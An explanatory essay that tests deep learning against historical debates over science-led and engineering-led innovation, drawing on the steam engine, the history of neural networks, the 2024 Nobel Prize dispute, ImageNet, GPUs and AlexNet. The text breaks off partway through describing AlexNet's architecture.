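# Deep learning as a test of science-led and engineering-led innovation

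## What does it mean for an innovation to be led by science or by engineering?

In deep learning, a programmer sets up a neural network, a program made of layers of simple numerical units, and a training procedure uses examples to adjust the strengths of the connections between the units. Researchers had studied such networks for decades before 2012, when one called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Chatbots, translation systems and programs that predict the shapes of proteins now use the same family of methods. Engineers can build these systems and measure how well they perform, but find it much harder to explain why the systems perform so well or what a particular one is doing inside.

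Deep learning is a good test of an old question about where new technology comes from. An innovation is science-led if existing explanatory knowledge guided its decisive step. It is engineering-led if its makers found that step by building and testing towards a performance goal, before anyone could explain why it worked. Quanta Magazine's *The Uselessness of Useful Knowledge* recounts that the AI researcher Ali Rahimi likened deep learning to alchemy in 2017, and that Yann LeCun, one of deep learning's pioneers, thinks many fields have passed through such a phase of trial and error. Historians and economists have had much the same argument about older machines, and their distinctions are useful here.

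### The linear model and its critics

The linear model of innovation is the view that basic research, which aims at a general understanding of nature, leads to applied research, then to development and products. The model is usually traced to Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed American research during the Second World War. Bush (1945), in *Science*, told the US president that new products rest on new principles, that these principles come from basic research, and that such research is therefore a kind of capital. A few years later the National Science Foundation, the new American agency for funding research, said in an annual report that basic research, applied research and development form a sequence in which each stage depends on the one before. Works in Progress' *Innovation is not linear* (2020) quotes the passage.

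Perhaps few people ever believed this model in such a simple form. The historian Edgerton, in *The ‘Haldane Principle’ and other invented traditions in science policy*, argues that academics invented it in the 1980s as a description of the past, that it is not in Bush's report, and that no serious analyst held it. He quotes Sir Henry Tizard, a senior British government scientist, who said in 1948 that the most important thing for industry was to apply what people already knew. Godin (2006), in *The Linear model of innovation*, suggests that the model developed more slowly, in three steps taken by three research communities, and thinks it survives criticism mainly because official statistics rely on it. The National Science Foundation's report is evidence against Edgerton's date, since it printed the sequence thirty years before the 1980s. But he is probably right that people who ran large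 technical projects knew better than to believe the model. It is most useful as an extreme with which to compare real cases.

In the engineering-led view, the artefact comes first and the explanation comes later, if at all. Kline and Rosenberg's *An Overview of Innovation* puts design at the centre of innovation, where the linear model puts research. Designers try something, it fails or partly works, and they redesign it. They use science throughout, but mostly science they already know or can look up, and they turn to new research only when that isn't enough. Sometimes they manage without the relevant science. Inventors built the bicycle and improved it for a century without an accepted theory of why a bicycle with a rider stays upright.

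Much of the gain also comes after the invention, through small changes that few people outside the trade notice. Kline and Rosenberg give the example of electric power stations, which burned seven pounds of coal per kilowatt-hour in 1910 and less than nine-tenths of a pound in the 1960s. Better alloys, hotter boilers and improved turbines all contributed, and no single breakthrough accounts for the difference.

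Technology can also give scientists new things to study. Stokes, in *Completing the Bush Model*, describes how Irving Langmuir became fascinated by the surfaces of electronic components that General Electric was manufacturing. No scientist had seen such surfaces before the company made them. Langmuir won a Nobel Prize for working out their physics, and his work also laid the basis for company patents.

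The Works in Progress essay takes a middle position that fits many of these examples. Inventors can work somewhat beyond what science has explained, either filling in the missing knowledge by experiment or doing without it, but they cannot get too far ahead. Bell Labs, the telephone company's research laboratory, could develop the transistor by tinkering only because physicists had already identified semiconductors as a kind of material.

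### What the steam engine owed to science

The steam engine is the standard example in this debate, often through the saying "Science owes more to the steam engine than the steam engine owes to science." Today in Science History's *Science owes more to the steam engine* could trace the saying no further than an attribution to the physiologist Lawrence Henderson. The claim is partly right, but how far depends on which steam engine and which science one means.

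Thomas Newcomen built his engine in 1712 to pump water out of mines. Steam from a boiler fills a cylinder beneath a piston. A spray of cold water condenses the steam, which leaves a near-vacuum, and the weight of the air pushes the piston down. The steam itself does very little pushing. The piston pulls on one end of a large beam, and the other end lifts the pump rod. Fresh steam then enters and the cycle repeats, up to about fifteen times a minute.

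People had only recently learned of this force. In *The Rise of Modern Science as a Fundamental Pre-Condition*, the historian of science Cohen (2009) traces this knowledge to Galileo, who learned from craftsmen that suction pumps cannot raise water more than about ten metres. Galileo's followers experimented with columns of mercury and concluded that the weight of the air held the liquid up, with an empty space above it. Otto von Guericke then demonstrated the force in public, Christiaan Huygens sketched an engine that would create the vacuum with gunpowder, and his assistant Denis Papin replaced the gunpowder with boiling water. Papin's device did not work in practice. Newcomen gave the engine a separate boiler, a valve to let out trapped air, and a mechanism that opened and shut the other valves automatically.

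Cohen argues that nobody could have invented Newcomen's steam engine by trial and error alone. Medieval organ builders used the physics of overtones centuries before anyone understood it, because they could cut pipes and listen. But he thinks nobody would assemble the parts of an engine that depends on repeatedly making a vacuum without already knowing what a vacuum could do. This argument rests on what Cohen finds conceivable, as he partly admits. A record of what Newcomen had read or heard would be better evidence. Crawford (2018) relates that the physicist Robert Hooke advised Newcomen in 1703 to drive the piston by vacuum alone, but he provides no letter to support this.

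Sceptics argue that most industrial inventions before about 1875 owed virtually nothing to science, and that a century or more separated Galileo's generation from the start of industrialisation. Cohen, who takes this case from a millennium issue of *The Economist*, concedes much of it. He surveyed about a dozen crafts to which seventeenth-century scholars tried to apply mathematics, including shipboard navigation, gunnery and river control, and found that the new theory repeatedly failed to change working practice. He thinks this was mainly because the scholars underestimated how messy the real world is. Their models left out factors that mattered as much as the ones they included.

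John Smeaton and James Watt later improved Newcomen's engine in different ways. Smeaton changed one feature of the design at a time and raised its efficiency from roughly 0.5 to 1 per cent. Watt investigated where all the heat was going. He measured that steam could bring about six times its own weight of cold water to the boil, but could not see why. His friend Joseph Black, a scientist at Glasgow, explained this with his theory of latent heat, in which water absorbs a large amount of heat when it turns to steam and releases it when it condenses. The engine's cylinder had to stay hot to avoid wasting steam but had to be cold to condense it, so in the 1760s Watt decided to condense the steam in a separate vessel. Crawford traces the idea directly to Black's theory, while Cohen gives more of the credit to Watt's own discoveries, but in both accounts Watt understood something about heat before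 he designed the condenser.

Watt did not have thermodynamics, the general science of heat and work. Norton (2021), in *How Analogy Helped Create the New Science of Thermodynamics*, dates its creation to a book that Sadi Carnot published in 1824, more than a century after Newcomen's first engine. Carnot wanted to know how efficient any heat engine could be, whatever its construction, and he had working engines to think about. According to Crawford, engineers need thermodynamics to optimise an engine but not to invent one. So the saying about steam and science is true of the theory of heat, but not of the theory of air pressure.

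### Three things that people call science

Some of this disagreement comes from the word "science", which covers at least three things.

Science can contribute explanatory theory, a general account that explains results or predicts them before anyone measures them. Richard Trevithick, who built high-pressure steam engines around 1800, got a small piece of such theory from the mathematician Davies Giddy. Trevithick asked how much power he would lose by letting used steam escape into the air instead of condensing it. Giddy answered at once that the loss would be one atmosphere of pressure, however high the boiler pressure.

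Systematic experiment does not require new theory. Smeaton is the clearest example. By Cohen's account, he was more immersed in the new science than Watt was, and he took his experimental method from it. His trials produced a better engine and a reliable record of which changes helped. Such a record describes a regularity under the conditions he tried, but it is little help in predicting what will happen under others.

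People also use "science" to mean research funded out of curiosity, with no product in view. This describes the motive and the funding. Stokes separates the motive from the content by asking whether researchers seek fundamental understanding and, separately, whether they have a use in mind. Niels Bohr sought only understanding in his work on the atom. Thomas Edison wanted a commercial lighting system and gave his staff no time to investigate underlying causes. Louis Pasteur wanted both understanding and practical results, and founded much of microbiology while trying to stop wine from spoiling and silkworms from dying.

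A single case can therefore be strongly science-led in one sense and only weakly so in another. Langmuir produced theory while working for a company. A laboratory can run thousands of careful experiments to develop a product without producing any theory, and observers will disagree about whether that is science.

### Four tests for a case

Four questions help to place an innovation between the two extremes:

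1. What did the inventors know beforehand?
2. What were they aiming at?
3. Which missing input had held the field back?
4. Could anyone explain the result afterwards?

Prior scientific knowledge matters most in deciding whether an innovation is science-led, but it must have guided the decisive step. Almost any modern machine depends somewhere on mechanics and electromagnetism, so a looser test would count almost everything as science-led. Cohen helpfully asks whether the inventors used the principle consciously and whether they needed to.

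People's aims are weaker evidence of whether science or engineering led an innovation. Pasteur and Carnot both had practical aims, and both produced fundamental theory. But aims affect what people investigate. Edison noticed a strange effect in a heated filament in a vacuum, wrote it down and carried on with his lamps. Stokes repeats Rosenberg's suggestion that Edison might have shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the electron if he had investigated the effect.

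The missing input may be knowledge, but it can also be demand or working parts. Edward Jenner's smallpox vaccine dates from 1796, but nobody repeated the success with another disease for almost ninety years, until germ theory supplied the understanding that vaccine makers had lacked. Chemists had largely finished the basic science of synthetic rubber before the First World War, but the product had to wait until the Second, when natural rubber became scarce and expensive. Newcomen's engine counts as science-led by the test of prior knowledge, because its principle came from science. It counts as engineering-led by the test of the missing input, because Papin already had the principle but lacked a boiler and a set of valves that worked.

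The explanation for an innovation can come long after it is in use. Manufacturers sold aspirin from 1899, but nobody knew how it worked until 1971. A late explanation does not make an innovation science-led, though it may well change what engineers can do next.

### How a neural network learns

Applying these tests to deep learning requires a rough idea of what its engineers do. Each unit in a neural network takes in numbers, multiplies each by a connection strength, adds up the results, and applies a simple fixed rule to the sum, such as replacing negative values with zero. The output becomes an input to units in the next layer. The connection strengths are the network's main parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Large networks have billions of them.

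The smallest possible example has one parameter, *w*, and predicts an output by multiplying its input by *w*. Suppose the input is 2, the correct output is 10, and *w* starts at 3. The prediction is 6, which is 4 too low. A common measure of error is the square of the difference, here 16.

Now raise *w* slightly, to 3.01. The prediction becomes 6.02 and the error falls to about 15.84. The error has dropped by about 0.16 for a rise of 0.01 in *w*, a slope of roughly −16, and calculus gives −16 exactly. Since the slope is negative, *w* should go up. The training rule is:

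new *w* = old *w* − (step size × slope)

With a step size of 0.05, *w* moves from 3 to 3.8. The prediction is now 7.6 and the error is 5.76. A second step takes *w* to 4.28 and the error to about 2.07, and further steps bring *w* closer to 5, the correct value. With a step size of 0.3, however, the first step overshoots to 7.8, and the error rises to 31.36. For real networks, developers usually try several step sizes and keep the one that works best.

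A real network has a slope for every parameter, and the full list of slopes is the gradient. The backpropagation algorithm computes the whole list with only as much arithmetic as a few runs of the network. Training repeats the step many thousands of times or more, each time on a few new examples, and the total arithmetic is called the compute.

A network with enough parameters can memorize its training examples, so a low error on them is weak evidence that it will perform well on new ones. Developers therefore test the network on data they left out of training. Good performance on this unseen data is called generalization. When many groups use the same task and scoring rule, they have a benchmark and can compare quite different designs by their scores.

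No one has to understand the solution at any point in this procedure. The developers choose the network's layout, the data and the measure of error, and training finds the parameters. Researchers must still explain why training finds parameters that generalize and what computation a particular set of parameters carries out, and answering one question may not answer the other.

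## Did neural networks come out of brain science and physics?

The idea of a network of simple units is older than the training procedure just described, and it came from people who wanted to understand brains. Later designs borrowed from experiments on animal vision and from the physics of magnets. These origins are the best evidence for the view that deep learning is science-led. Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022), in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, say that the current AI revolution grew mainly from the work of researchers trying to understand how brains compute. Their co-authors include Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who built some of the systems in question. In 2024 the physicist John Hopfield and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics for their work on neural networks. Testing the claim requires looking at what the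 engineers took from the science each time and what they left behind.

### The neuron as a logical switch

In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943), the neuroscientist McCulloch and the logician Pitts treated the firing of a neuron as a statement that is either true or false, because a neuron either fires or does not. Their model neuron multiplies each input by a weight, which is the strength of the connection, and adds up the results, as a modern unit does. It fires if the total passes a threshold. With two inputs of weight 1 and a threshold of 1.5, it fires only when both inputs are on, which is the logical operation "and". Lowering the threshold to 0.5 turns it into "or". McCulloch and Pitts showed that networks of such units can represent a wide range of logical expressions.

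They also showed that many different assumptions about real neurons lead to networks that give the same results, though perhaps not in the same time. So the field's founding paper already gave readers a reason to ignore biological detail. *Integrating Model Development Across Computational Neuroscience, Cognitive Science and Machine Learning* traces the work partly to Alan Turing's theory of computation, as well as to biology.

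McCulloch and Pitts offered no procedure for learning the weights from examples. The psychologist Donald Hebb suggested in 1949 that a connection between two neurons grows stronger when both are repeatedly active together. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, built a machine that adjusted its own weights. *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, describes this machine, the Mark I Perceptron, as having a 400-pixel camera, 512 adjustable weights and eight outputs.

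The arithmetic behind simple neural networks is older than the machines that ran it. Schmidhuber (2022) points out in *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* that a network with one layer of weights and no threshold is mathematically the same as the method of least squares, which Adrien-Marie Legendre published in 1805. Brain science contributed the idea of wiring many simple units together more than it contributed the formula.

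Rosenblatt's design also had a provable limit. A single unit cannot be set to fire when exactly one of its two inputs is on and not otherwise. It must not fire when both are off, so the threshold cannot be below zero. Each weight alone must exceed the threshold, so the two together exceed it as well, and the unit also fires when both inputs are on. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert set out such limits in an influential 1969 book. An extra layer removes this one: one unit computes "or", another computes "and", and a final unit fires when "or" is on and "and" is off.

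Few researchers knew how to train a network with several layers of weights, although Schmidhuber notes that Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa had done it in Ukraine in 1965. Many people concluded that neural networks would never be of much use. Minsky and Papert's theoretical result was correct, but it helped turn researchers away from the approach that eventually worked.

Today's networks still use the weighted sum, but engineers have dropped the all-or-none firing from which McCulloch and Pitts began. This is because training relies on how the output responds to slight changes in each weight, and such changes usually make no difference to a unit that can only be on or off.

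### From a cat's visual cortex to reading cheques

The link is closer for the convolutional network, the type that AlexNet used. It begins with David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who made their key observation partly by accident. According to *The life of the cortical column*, they had shown a cat spots of light, but cells in its visual cortex had not fired. In 1958 they slid a black dot into their instrument, and a cell suddenly began to fire rapidly.

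Lindsay (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*, describes two types of cell that Hubel and Wiesel found. A "simple" cell responds to a light or dark bar at a particular angle in a particular place. A "complex" cell also responds best to one angle, but it responds just as strongly when the bar is in any of several nearby places. They concluded that a complex cell probably receives signals from several simple cells.

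In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima turned this into a computer model, the Neocognitron. His S-cells, named after simple cells, apply the same small grid of weights at every location in the image, so each one detects the same feature in its own patch. His C-cells, named after complex cells, combine S-cells from different locations, so the feature's exact position matters less. Fukushima stacked several pairs of S-cell and C-cell layers.

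In 1989, LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs kept Fukushima's layout but changed the training. Fukushima's weights had developed through repeated exposure to unlabelled images, whereas LeCun's group used labelled examples and backpropagation. Their network read handwritten digits, and from the mid-1990s several American banks used the method to read cheques.

Using the same weights across the whole image greatly reduces the number a layer needs. A grid of 5 by 5 weights fits into an image of 100 by 100 pixels in 9,216 positions. If every position shares the same weights, the layer needs only 25. It would need 230,400 if each position had its own weights, and about 92 million if each unit were connected to every pixel.

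However, Fukushima did not get the idea of weight sharing from the cat's visual system. In *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, Gershman (2024) notes that Hubel and Wiesel's 1959 data contradict it. The simple cells differed in shape, and the patches of the visual field to which they responded ranged from 4 to 10 degrees across. The cells also differed in how they responded to movement and to each eye, and Fukushima left these properties out of his model. He wanted the model to recognise a pattern wherever it appears, and using identical copies of one detector is a good way to do that. Gershman thinks this biologically implausible assumption had great practical value because it left far fewer weights to learn.

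The local patches and the alternation of detecting and combining are science-led by Cohen's test, which is whether inventors used a principle consciously. It is harder to say whether Fukushima needed the recordings from cats to think of them. Lindsay takes AlexNet's success as showing that the features neuroscientists had found can support vision, given suitable data and learning algorithms. But nobody could have established that from the recordings, and Zador and colleagues acknowledge a gap of several decades between the discovery and its use in modern machine learning. Since 2012, designers have varied the number of layers and much else to raise benchmark scores. Lindsay writes that in this work "correspondence with biology is not a driving factor."

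### Energy, magnets and memory

Hopfield started from physics. In a magnetic material each atom acts as a tiny magnet that influences its neighbours, and whole regions can line up without anything directing them. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024) sets out how he carried the mathematics over to a neural network in 1982. Each node *i* has a state *s*ᵢ of 0 or 1, and each pair of nodes has a connection of strength *w*ᵢⱼ, the same in both directions. The energy of the whole network is:

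*E* = −Σ *w*ᵢⱼ *s*ᵢ *s*ⱼ

where the sum runs over all pairs of nodes. To run the network, the program picks a node at random and adds up the strengths of its connections to nodes that are on. If the total is positive, the node switches on, and otherwise it switches off. This can never raise the energy, so the network eventually settles.

Hopfield used the resting states as memories. To store the pattern 1, 1, 1, 0 in four nodes, for example, the network follows Hebb's idea and gives the first three nodes connections of +1 to one another and −1 to the fourth. A damaged copy, 1, 1, 0, 0, has an energy of −1. Its third node receives a total of +2 and switches on, which lowers the energy to −3 and restores the pattern. Hopfield worked with 30 nodes and 435 connections, and found 100 nodes too much for his computer, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *They used physics to find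 patterns in information* (2024). Physicists could soon calculate the network's storage capacity on paper with methods from the theory of disordered magnets, though such calculations are rare in the history of neural networks.

Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski, a student of Hopfield's, then made the switching random. In their Boltzmann machine, a node with a strongly positive total almost always turns on, but a node with a total near zero may go either way. After running for long enough, the network is in any given state with probability:

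*P* ∝ e^(−*E*/*T*)

where *T* is a fictitious temperature that sets how random the switching is. The formula comes from Ludwig Boltzmann's nineteenth-century physics, and it makes low-energy states the most probable. Some of the nodes hold the data, and the others, the hidden nodes, can come to represent its underlying causes.

Training alternates between two phases. In the first, the program fixes an example on the data nodes, runs the network until the probabilities stabilise, and strengthens the connection between any two nodes that are both on. In the second, the network runs freely, and the program weakens the connections between nodes that are both on. On average, these changes follow the gradient that makes the training data more probable. In *Geoffrey Hinton's 2024 Nobel Prize Lecture*, Hinton (2024) recalls that he and Sejnowski were completely convinced that the brain must work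 this way, but the machine took far too long to settle. Seventeen years later, he found that removing the connections between hidden nodes and cutting the free-running phase short made it fast enough to use.

In 2006 Hinton and his colleagues stacked these restricted Boltzmann machines to give a deep network good starting weights, then trained it with backpropagation. This pretraining worked on deep networks that many researchers had thought impossible to train. In 2009 Hinton's students used it to beat existing methods at recognising fragments of speech, and by 2012 Google had such a system in production. But researchers soon found other ways to set the starting weights and stopped using Boltzmann machines. Hinton calls them "historical enzymes" because they helped the field through a transition and were then no longer needed.

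The Boltzmann machine is clearly science-led, since its inventors derived its learning rule from an equation in physics. But most networks today have neither its two-way connections nor its slow settling into equilibrium.

### The 2024 Nobel Prize and its critics

The Academy reasoned that neural networks closely resemble the models physicists use for magnets, and that Hopfield and Hinton used this resemblance to develop methods that led to deep learning. Physics Today's *Nobel Prize highlights neural networks’ physics roots* (2024) gives much the same account. The Academy also acknowledges that the Boltzmann machine had limited practical use at first, and that other methods later matched the results of pretraining. It counts backpropagation among the key advances of the 1980s, though that method owes little to physics. Marcus, in *Two Nobel Prizes for AI, and Two Paths Forward*, grants that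 Hinton has profoundly influenced machine learning but finds it unclear exactly what he won the prize for, or how that work advanced physics.

Schmidhuber objected more fiercely, calling the award a prize for plagiarism in a reply to Bradford's *IAIFI Research Panel* (2025), which announced a discussion about it. He argues that Shun-Ichi Amari published essentially the same network in 1972, ten years before Hopfield, who did not cite that paper. He acknowledges that Hopfield also analyzed the network's storage capacity and showed that it settles when its nodes update one at a time. The Academy cites Amari's paper, but only in a string of six references. Schmidhuber also credits Ivakhnenko and Lapa with being the first to train deep networks layer by layer. His own laboratory developed several important networks, and he admits that his history of the field may seem to involve a conflict of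 interest.

The neural-network theorist Grossberg (2024) also claimed priority, and Sara Solla replied that he was ignoring Hopfield's 1982 paper.

Priority matters for who deserved the medal but hardly affects whether physics came first. By Schmidhuber's own account, Amari adapted a model of magnetism that Wilhelm Lenz and Ernst Ising had worked out in the 1920s. If Schmidhuber is right, neural networks borrowed from physics ten years earlier than in the Academy's account.

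His other objection weakens the science-led case more. He says networks of this kind are irrelevant to modern AI, which depends on backpropagation. This is probably a little too strong, because pretraining persuaded people to take deep networks seriously. *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology* also mentions a close relationship between Hopfield's model and transformers, the networks behind current language models. But theorists found that relationship after engineers built the transformer, so it cannot have guided the design.

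### Inspiration or theory?

Defenders of neuroscience tend to say that it inspired AI, but this claim can be stronger or weaker than it sounds. Zhi-Hua Zhou, a machine-learning researcher, says in *Inspired, but not mimicking* that brain research can suggest what to try, while mathematics and engineering usually have to supply the means. Hassabis et al. (2017), in *Neuroscience Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, value neuroscience more highly, as a rich source of new algorithms and designs. They add that the brain is the only existing proof that such intelligence is possible. That proof may well have helped people like Hinton to persist with networks that were not yet working.

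Physics offered Newcomen more guidance than neuroscience offered the designers of neural networks. Someone who knows the air pressure can calculate how hard it will push on a piston before building the engine. Nobody could calculate from Hubel and Wiesel's recordings how well a network would read digits, or even tell which of the cells' many properties to copy. Gershman thinks people cannot find the principles of computation just by looking at neurons, because they first need a framework, which usually comes from another field such as information theory or statistical physics. Zador and colleagues, who disagree with him, concede that their programme's greatest challenge is to determine which details of the brain matter for AI.

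Engineers chose which features of the brain to copy largely by building networks and seeing what worked. They kept the weighted sum and the local patches, and dropped the on-off firing and the variety among cells. They also replaced Hebb's rule with backpropagation, which Hinton considers rather implausible as a theory of how the brain learns. A history that lists only the features they kept makes the brain look like a better guide than it was.

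Ideas have also travelled from AI to neuroscience. Lindsay describes a 2014 study in which networks that were better at recognising objects also better predicted the activity of neurons in a monkey's visual cortex. This is some evidence that Fukushima had copied something important, but it came two years after AlexNet. Gershman concludes that ideas have flowed mostly in this direction. In *From generative AI to the brain*, Gros (2025) urges neuroscientists to investigate whether the principles behind generative AI also operate in the brain.

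### Who paid in the unpopular years

Long-term funding could have made deep learning possible even if theory did not guide it, because a funder can keep people working on an approach for decades without anyone knowing why it should succeed.

The US military funded Rosenblatt's Perceptron as an experiment in image recognition. Funding for neural networks dried up for a while after Minsky and Papert's book. The revival of the 1980s happened mostly outside the leading AI laboratories. Hsu (2025), in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, credits cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, where Hinton was a postdoctoral fellow. In 1980, Hopfield moved from Princeton to Caltech, where he could freely use computers for his own experiments.

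Bell Labs had a more practical aim. Its work on reading digits began in the mid-1980s with examples from the US Postal Service, which wanted machines to read ZIP codes. Its engineers also worked on special chips for neural networks. In 1996 NCR built the technology into its commercial cheque readers.

Hinton moved to Toronto in 1987, partly because he opposed American computer scientists' involvement in the "Star Wars" missile defence programme. From 2004 to 2013 he directed a neural computation programme funded by the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. The pretraining work of 2006 falls in this period.

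Of these funders, the Canadian institute comes closest to Bush's picture of basic research as a kind of capital, while the military and Bell Labs had uses in mind from the start. All of them helped keep researchers and their skills available, but neural networks remained marginal until the 2010s. According to Hsu, neural networks could not consistently beat other methods until researchers had far more training data from the web and cheap computing power from graphics chips, which video hardware makers had developed for other purposes.

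## Why did neural networks win at image recognition in 2012?

AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet contest with an error rate of 15.3 per cent, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. Hsu names two conditions that explain part of that gap: data from the web and cheap graphics chips. AlexNet's designers also had ideas about how to build and train it. A theory of neural networks could have guided those ideas, but it could not have made chips cheaper or put millions of photographs online. Whether AlexNet counts as science-led therefore depends partly on how much the ideas contributed to the win.

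### Fourteen million labelled photographs

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li built ImageNet at Princeton and Stanford in the late 2000s. As a doctoral student, she had collected 9,000 pictures in 101 categories and found that her algorithms did better when trained on this set than on smaller, less varied ones. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* recounts that she then became obsessed with the vision scientist Irving Biederman's estimate that an average person recognises roughly 30,000 kinds of object. Li wanted a dataset that covered all the common ones.

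Li took her categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning and arranges the groups in a hierarchy. For example, a husky is a kind of working dog, which is a kind of dog, which is a kind of carnivore. She kept only the nouns for countable things, which left about 22,000.

*ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) describes how the team found its pictures. They entered the name of each category into several image search engines, then tried longer phrases such as "whippet dog" and translations into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This gave them more than 10,000 candidate images per category on average. But only about one search result in ten showed the right thing, so people had to check every image.

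Li first planned to hire Princeton undergraduates. Li and Deng (2017), in *Where have we been?*, set out the sum that ended this plan. It assumes 40,000 categories, 10,000 candidates in each, three people to check each picture, and a speed of two pictures per second:

40,000 × 10,000 × 3 ÷ 2 = 600,000,000 seconds ≈ 19 years

They also considered letting algorithms do some of the labelling, but a machine-labelled dataset can only be as good as the best algorithms of the time. Then Li heard about Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Between 2007 and 2010, about 49,000 workers in 167 countries labelled pictures for ImageNet.

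The workers often disagreed about fine distinctions, so the team asked for more votes on difficult categories. If two workers said yes and none said no, a picture was 97 per cent likely to show a cat, but only 83 per cent likely to show a Burmese cat. Independent checkers later found that 99.7 per cent of the labels in a sample of 80 categories were correct. ImageNet had 3.2 million pictures when Deng and colleagues described it in 2009. By August 2014 it had 14,197,122, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014).

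Many people thought this was a waste of effort. A mentor told Li in 2007 that she had taken the idea much too far, and other researchers doubted that existing algorithms could benefit from so many pictures. The conference that accepted the 2009 paper gave it a poster rather than a talk.

Li's team did not foresee the result either. Deng and colleagues tested their data with methods that compare a new picture with the most similar stored ones. Li and Deng list the revival of neural networks among ImageNet's unexpected outcomes, and add that few researchers ever used the WordNet hierarchy. Vision science and linguistics thus helped set the dataset's size and contents, but they did not indicate which method would use it best.

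### Why a contest mattered more than a dataset

In 2010 Li turned part of ImageNet into an annual contest, with about 1.2 million training pictures in 1,000 categories. The organisers withheld the correct labels for at least 100,000 test pictures. A program could make five guesses per picture, and its top-5 error was the share of pictures for which all five were wrong. Allowing five guesses is reasonable because a picture may show several things but has only one official label.

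| Year | Winner | Type of system | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and partners | Hand-designed features | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox | Hand-designed features | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | Convolutional network | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | Convolutional network | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | Convolutional network | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | Convolutional network | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | Convolutional network | 2.25% |

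AlexNet's figure here is for the version trained only on the contest's pictures. For comparison, Li and Deng put human error at 5.1 per cent, citing the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had tested himself against a network.

The winners in 2010 and 2011 relied on support vector machines, then a standard method of classification. The winning error rate fell from 28.2 to 25.8 per cent, though the two figures are not strictly comparable because the organisers replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories between the contests. Li was disappointed by how little the results improved, and began to wonder if ImageNet was too hard for most algorithms. The established methods seem to have stalled, since the best team without a neural network in 2012 had an error rate of 26.2 per cent, slightly worse than the previous year's winner.

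*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) argues that a shared, standardised competition drives progress and that a big dataset alone does not. This is plausible because when every team chooses its own pictures and scoring method, nobody can easily tell a better method from an easier test. With a common test, a team can see what the leaders did, copy it and try to improve on it. Keeping the test answers hidden also makes it harder to tune a program to the test by accident.

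A trusted benchmark can also persuade people who dislike the winning method. The contest used 100,000 test pictures, and Russakovsky and colleagues calculated a margin of error of less than half a percentage point for each of the top entries, so luck could not explain AlexNet's lead. In 2013 the contest attracted 24 teams, more than in the previous three years together, and the vast majority used convolutional networks. Hsu notes that almost none of the leading computer vision papers used neural networks before AlexNet and almost all did afterwards.

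Like Smeaton's trials of the steam engine, such a contest shows which design works better but not why. The organisers ended the main contest in 2017, when the best programs had little room left to improve on it.

Hand labels later became less important because developers found ways to train on material from the web that nobody had labelled for the purpose. A language model learns to predict the next word of a passage, and the correct answer is already in the passage. Pictures on the web often come with captions, and OpenAI trained a system called CLIP to match pictures with their accompanying text. It used 400 million pictures, almost thirty times as many as ImageNet contains. A developer can then adapt such a network to a particular task with far fewer labelled examples. In 2012, though, labelled pictures on ImageNet's scale were a real advance, and they existed only because Li had ignored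 the advice she was given.

### Chips built for video games

AlexNet has a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs. Each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs, so the layer needs about 16.8 million multiplications per picture. This operation is multiplication by a matrix, here a table of the weights. No output in the layer depends on any other, so a chip can calculate many of them at the same time. Backpropagation uses the same matrices in the opposite direction, and a chip can split up that work just as easily.

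An ordinary processor does most of its work one step at a time. A graphics processor, or GPU, contains hundreds of simple units that work side by side, because a video game has to draw many parts of the screen at once. The GPUs that trained AlexNet had 512 units each.

In 2006, the chip company Nvidia announced CUDA, a system for running non-graphics programs on its GPUs. According to Understanding AI, the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, hoped that scientists would use it for tasks such as weather simulation and oil exploration, and was not thinking specifically about neural networks. Investors saw little demand for it. Nvidia's share price had fallen by 70 per cent by the end of 2008, although the financial crisis must have contributed, and downloads of CUDA declined for three years after 2009.

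A few researchers had already run neural networks on graphics chips. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) mentions an example from 2004. Hinton's group used CUDA for its speech work in 2009. Hinton then told a thousand machine-learning researchers to buy Nvidia's cards and asked the company for a free one, which it refused to give him.

Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012) estimated in *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* that careful GPU code ran 50 to 100 times faster than ordinary code on a standard processor, and that standard computers were more than 60,000 times faster than those of the early 1990s. On these figures, the total speed-up was several million times. Most of it came from twenty years of steady improvement in ordinary chips, and graphics chips supplied the last and smaller part.

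AlexNet took five to six days to train on two GPUs. On hardware 50 times slower, one run would have taken about nine months. The designers needed many runs. Hsu relates that Krizhevsky spent about a year adjusting the network and retraining it on a computer in his bedroom. Faster chips therefore made it practical both to train a bigger network and to design it by trial and error.

### What was new in AlexNet

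*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, describes a network with eight layers of weights. The first five are convolutional, like those LeCun's group had used to read digits. The first layer takes a colour picture 224 pixels square and moves 96 small grids of weights across it, four pixels at a time. Each grid covers 11 by 11 pixels and detects one feature, such as an edge at a particular angle or a blob of colour. The next four layers contain 256, 384, 384 and 256 detectors, which detect patterns in the previous layer's output. The two layers after that have 4,096 units each, and every unit is connected to everything in the preceding layer. The final layer gives a probability for each of the 1,000 categories.

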